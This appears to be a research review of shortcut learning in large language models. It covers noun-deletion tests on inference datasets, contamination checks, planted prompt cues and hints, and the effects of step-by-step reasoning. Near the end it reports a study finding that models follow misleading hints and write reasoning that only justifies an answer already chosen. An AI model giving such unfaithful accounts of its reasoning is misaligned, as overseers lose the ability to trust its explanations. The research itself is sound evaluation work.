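A released large language model has no counterpart trained without pretraining, so tests of it can show whether reliance on shortcuts persists after very large-scale pretraining, but not how much pretraining reduced it. Developers also train these models further on data they seldom publish, so outsiders cannot count the counterexamples a model has seen. Experiments that plant a token during fine-tuning, or rank features by strength, test what a pretrained model learns from new data. Most of the studies below instead change the input without updating the weights.

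### Sentence pairs without their nouns

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight large language models in November 2026 by deleting words that the task seems to need. Without nouns, "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge" become "The was paid by the" and "The paid the", and a person can no longer tell who paid whom. A model that still classifies many such pairs correctly must be using something else, such as a negation word in the hypothesis or memory of the original item.

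They used MNLI and ANLI, a newer inference dataset in three rounds. ANLI's annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models, which left fewer cues. To compare models with different ordinary accuracy, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy on intact text − chance).

RoBERTa, fine-tuned on intact MNLI, scored 87.8% on intact pairs and 72.8% on pairs without nouns. Chance is 33.3% with three labels, so the model scored 54.5 points above chance on intact pairs and 39.5 points above chance without nouns. R is therefore 39.5 / 54.5, or 72%.

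Large models that have not been trained on the task also tend to give the same answer every time when the text is damaged. When nouns were removed, Muse Glimmer 30B gave one answer to 96% of MNLI items. Accuracy then falls towards chance, even if the model's scores for the three answers still carry some information about the right one. Where these scores were available, the researchers subtracted each answer's average score over all items before picking the highest. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this correction raised R on MNLI from 22% to 49%.

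| System | MNLI, intact accuracy | MNLI, R without nouns | ANLI, intact accuracy | ANLI, R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
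| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, reasons first | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The systems that answer directly all kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference. The OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion weights, which were trained on the same data, kept 68% and 70% on MNLI. Adding five solved examples without nouns to the prompt did not help them more than five intact ones.

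Grok 4.7, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, is the exception, with 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Reasoning may be the cause, but the evidence is weak. The result comes from one model and the first 400 items of each task, which leaves the MNLI figure uncertain by roughly 12 points either way. Grok also returns no answer scores, so the researchers could not correct its results for answer bias. Mistral Large 3, the only other large model scored on raw answers, has the next smallest gap between the two datasets.

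Unlike HANS, deleting nouns removes most of the core feature and measures what a model can do with the rest. A model that relies on a negation word when little else is left may not rely on it when the full sentence supports a different label.

### Leaked test items or shortcuts

MNLI has been on the web for years, so the models might recognise its items, even damaged ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways. They hid a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. The model recovered 29% of the MNLI words that appeared nowhere else in the pair, and a similar share in ANLI. They also measured the probability that two of the models assigned to the least likely words of each item. Finally, they searched OLMo's public pretraining data for exact sequences of 13 tokens. They found matches for premise text in 21% of MNLI items, compared with 72% and 71% in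 the first two rounds of ANLI, which draw on Wikipedia. In both datasets, only 1% to 4% of long hypotheses, which annotators wrote, had a match.

OLMo had therefore seen more of ANLI's source text, yet it lost more of its performance on ANLI. Within each dataset, it lost about as much on items whose premise appeared in the pretraining data as on the others. Of 80 such comparisons, 7 had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, compared with about 4 expected by chance, and the differences went in both directions.

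If models use shortcuts rather than memorisation, they should do best on items whose hypothesis gives the answer away. A simple word-counting classifier that saw only the hypothesis got 54.3% of MNLI right. Removing nouns reduced accuracy on these "easy" items by less than on the rest, with a difference of 7.5 points for the larger OLMo and 4.0 points for the smaller one. Keeping only nouns and verbs, which deletes words such as "not" and "never", reduced accuracy more on the easy items than on the others. Qwen3.8-27B behaved the same way. The models accessed through a provider did not, and removing nouns reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by 9.2 points more on the easy items than on the rest. These models may still have memorised MNLI.

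The researchers then wrote new items that none of the models could have seen. They took premises from Wikipedia text published after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write the hypotheses, either in MNLI's style or under instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. Volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept the 368 whose labels matched the intended ones: 168 in MNLI's style, 148 written to avoid the cues and 52 from revisions of Wikipedia articles. A negation word appeared in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of those written to avoid the cues.

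| Words left in the text | R, MNLI style | R, without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns (8 models) | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Only nouns and verbs (7 models) | 42–59 | 62–74 |

Each model kept more on the MNLI-style items when only the nouns were missing, and each model tested with nouns and verbs alone kept less on them. Memorisation cannot explain this reversal, and neither can a simple difference in difficulty, which would favour the same style in both rows. Some of the differences are small (53% against 49% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro), and the eight results are not independent because all the models answered the same items. Still, the reversal is convincing evidence that these models can exploit the cues.

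The models do not necessarily need the cues. On intact cue-free items, all eight scored between 93% and 98%, so they could draw the inference when the best-known cues were absent. One therefore cannot tell from a high MNLI score which method a model used. The check for leaks also covered only test items. If a model's training data included MNLI's training set, the model could have learned the cues from it, as RoBERTa did.

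Models can also do well on damaged text without relying on shortcuts. On yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance when the evidence passage was removed. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the more common answer, so the models were probably using medical knowledge.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis list several limitations. Their search covered the pretraining data of OLMo 2, not OLMo 3, and would miss paraphrased copies. They used one prompt per task, and one simple classifier to find the easy items. A single volunteer checked most of the new items, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer.

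### Shortcuts in the prompt

A large model can also pick up a shortcut from solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 and OPT models four labelled film reviews and added a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the examples with one label. They then added the same text to test reviews with the other label. OPT-13B's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 75.4% with the word and to 62.3% with the sentence, while OPT-1.3B's fell from 90.1% to 84.3% and 68.3%. Larger models usually lost more accuracy, but on product reviews the sentence lowered OPT-13B's accuracy by 35 points and OPT-2.7B's by 59.

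One marked example among the eight in the prompt did more damage than four marked examples did. The cue appeared only once, but that one example was an eighth of the evidence.

A year later, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested GPT-4 and seven other models with six kinds of cue, three of them from HANS. When they added an irrelevant truth such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses of MNLI pairs, which leaves the right label unchanged, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Adding solved examples to the prompt made some models do worse. Without examples, LLaMA 2 70B got 35% to 54% right on the three kinds of HANS pair where the overlap rules fail. With three random MNLI examples, it got less than 4% right on each of these kinds, but nearly 100% right where the rules work. GPT-4's accuracy changed much less.

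Later studies found similar weaknesses involving other cues. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on links between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject area. Its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are speculative, because nobody outside the companies that developed those models knows whether they were trained on the instruction dataset that contains the links.

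Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, studied hints such as "I believe the answer is B" in two small models, Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). When a hint came before the answer options, the models followed it more than half the time on questions they got wrong without help, whether the hint was right or wrong. The researchers then trained the models with four methods that reward giving the same answer with and without the hint. The training reduced the influence of right and wrong hints by about the same amount. It also worked mainly when the hint was in the same position as in training. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful effect.

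The hints affect the answer through a few attention heads that are already present after pretraining. When Gupta and colleagues reset those heads to their values on the prompt without a hint, they corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that remained after the extra training. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The extra training mostly reduced the weight these models gave to one version of the cue.

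### Hidden constraints

In February 2026, a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away became popular online because chatbots recommended walking. This was wrong because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. The distance is not strictly an irrelevant feature, since a short distance usually does favour walking, but here it suggests the wrong answer.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that the answer "drive" proves little, since a model might recommend driving whatever the errand. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp in a question about transport. The edit removes the constraint and reverses the choice that human raters prefer. The measure is selectivity:

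S = P(constrained choice | constraint present) − P(constrained choice | constraint removed).

A model that always recommends driving has an S of 0. The table shows four of the ten models, in versions from July 2026.

| | Constrained choice, constraint present | Constrained choice, constraint removed | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
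| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters, although the raters' score is inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep. Most models rarely missed a constraint and more often applied one that was absent. The exception was the car-wash type, in which an object has to be at the destination. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

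Li and colleagues also measured how seven open models weigh the two considerations. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded the log-odds of "walk" over "drive", for washing the car and for getting coffee. The two curves had nearly the same shape (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97), roughly

score for the car wash at distance d ≈ score for coffee at distance d + δ,

where δ was between −2.0 and −10.1. If the models had treated the car as a requirement, the first score would have been negative at every distance. Instead, the requirement added a fixed amount to a score that still depended on distance, much as the two features add up in the two-feature model. Six of the seven preferred walking at 100 metres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving, but mainly because it had little preference for walking even when the coffee was 10 metres away.

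### Reasoning before answering

A shortcut gives a quick answer, so writing out intermediate steps might lead a model to use the core feature instead. Yuan and colleagues concluded that asking a model to think step by step notably reduces its reliance on shortcuts. Their results below are percentages averaged over the three kinds of HANS pair, without solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Rule right, direct answer | Rule wrong, direct answer | Rule right, step by step | Rule wrong, step by step |
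|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.4 | 84.5 | 96.0 | 85.1 |
| Gemini-Pro | 82.6 | 64.5 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 98.2 | 16.3 | 55.4 | 57.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.5 | 82.0 | 77.1 | 72.2 |

LLaMA 2 13B improved by 41 points on pairs where the rule fails and lost 43 points on pairs where it works. It stopped following the rule but did little better than guessing. GPT-4 gained 14 points on one kind of pair and lost 12 on another, so its average hardly changed. These results support the claim that reasoning can break a model's habit of answering "entailment" without leading it to the right method, which is a weaker claim than Yuan and colleagues make.

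These were chat models prompted to reason. Grok 4.7 is from a later generation and always reasons before answering. Its similar losses on MNLI and ANLI are the best evidence that reasoning makes a difference. But on Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new items, Grok's results resembled those of the other models. With nouns removed, it kept 50% of its performance on MNLI-style items and 42% on cue-free items. Its loss was also 23 points smaller on MNLI-style items whose label can be guessed from the hypothesis alone than on other MNLI-style items.

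Telling models to think step by step made almost no difference to how they handled hidden constraints. When Li and colleagues tried it on four models, selectivity changed by between −0.013 and +0.009. Some of the models, such as DeepSeek R1, already reason by default, so the prompt may have added little. Asking R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity by 0.041, the only clear gain among twelve combinations of prompt and model. In a different kind of task, *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) found that step-by-step prompting made three GPT models less likely to see unsupported patterns, though they were still more likely to do so than people.

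More reasoning can also make models rely more on less predictive features. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict students' grades from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Hours of study had by far the strongest correlation with the real grades, at 0.73. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Results for other models were mixed, and Qwen3-32B improved.

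Adding 8 or 16 students with their real grades to the prompt largely corrected the problem, whereas solved examples had made LLaMA 2 70B worse on HANS. The results may differ because a list of students shows directly that sleep predicts grades poorly, while three random MNLI pairs are unlikely to include any exception to the overlap rule.

Gema and colleagues also added irrelevant probabilities to the question of how many fruits an apple and an orange make. Claude Opus 4's accuracy was nearly perfect without reasoning but fell to about 85–90% with long reasoning. They then sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, about 70% of DeepSeek R1's shortest answers were correct, compared with 30% of its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much more stable. Comparing answers to the same question rules out the possibility that longer answers are less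 accurate because harder questions produce them, but a model may also write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) found the same relationship between length and errors on a wider range of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when misleading text written for each question was added. Distractors of this kind are not cues that a model learned from labelled data, so these two studies are only indirect evidence about shortcuts. They show that extra reasoning gives a model more opportunity to use anything in the prompt, including irrelevant text.

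Written reasoning may not be what produces the answer, either. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave small Qwen models problems with a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In shortcut cases, which a model got right with the hint and wrong without it, the model was typically confident of its final answer from the first steps of its reasoning. In other cases its confidence rose gradually. The researchers conclude that the later steps justify a choice the model has already made. This pattern is not a reliable sign of a shortcut, however. On mathematics problems with such a hint, the researchers' measure of early confidence ranked a shortcut case above an ordinary one 78% of the time for a model with 3 billion weights, compared with 50% by chance.
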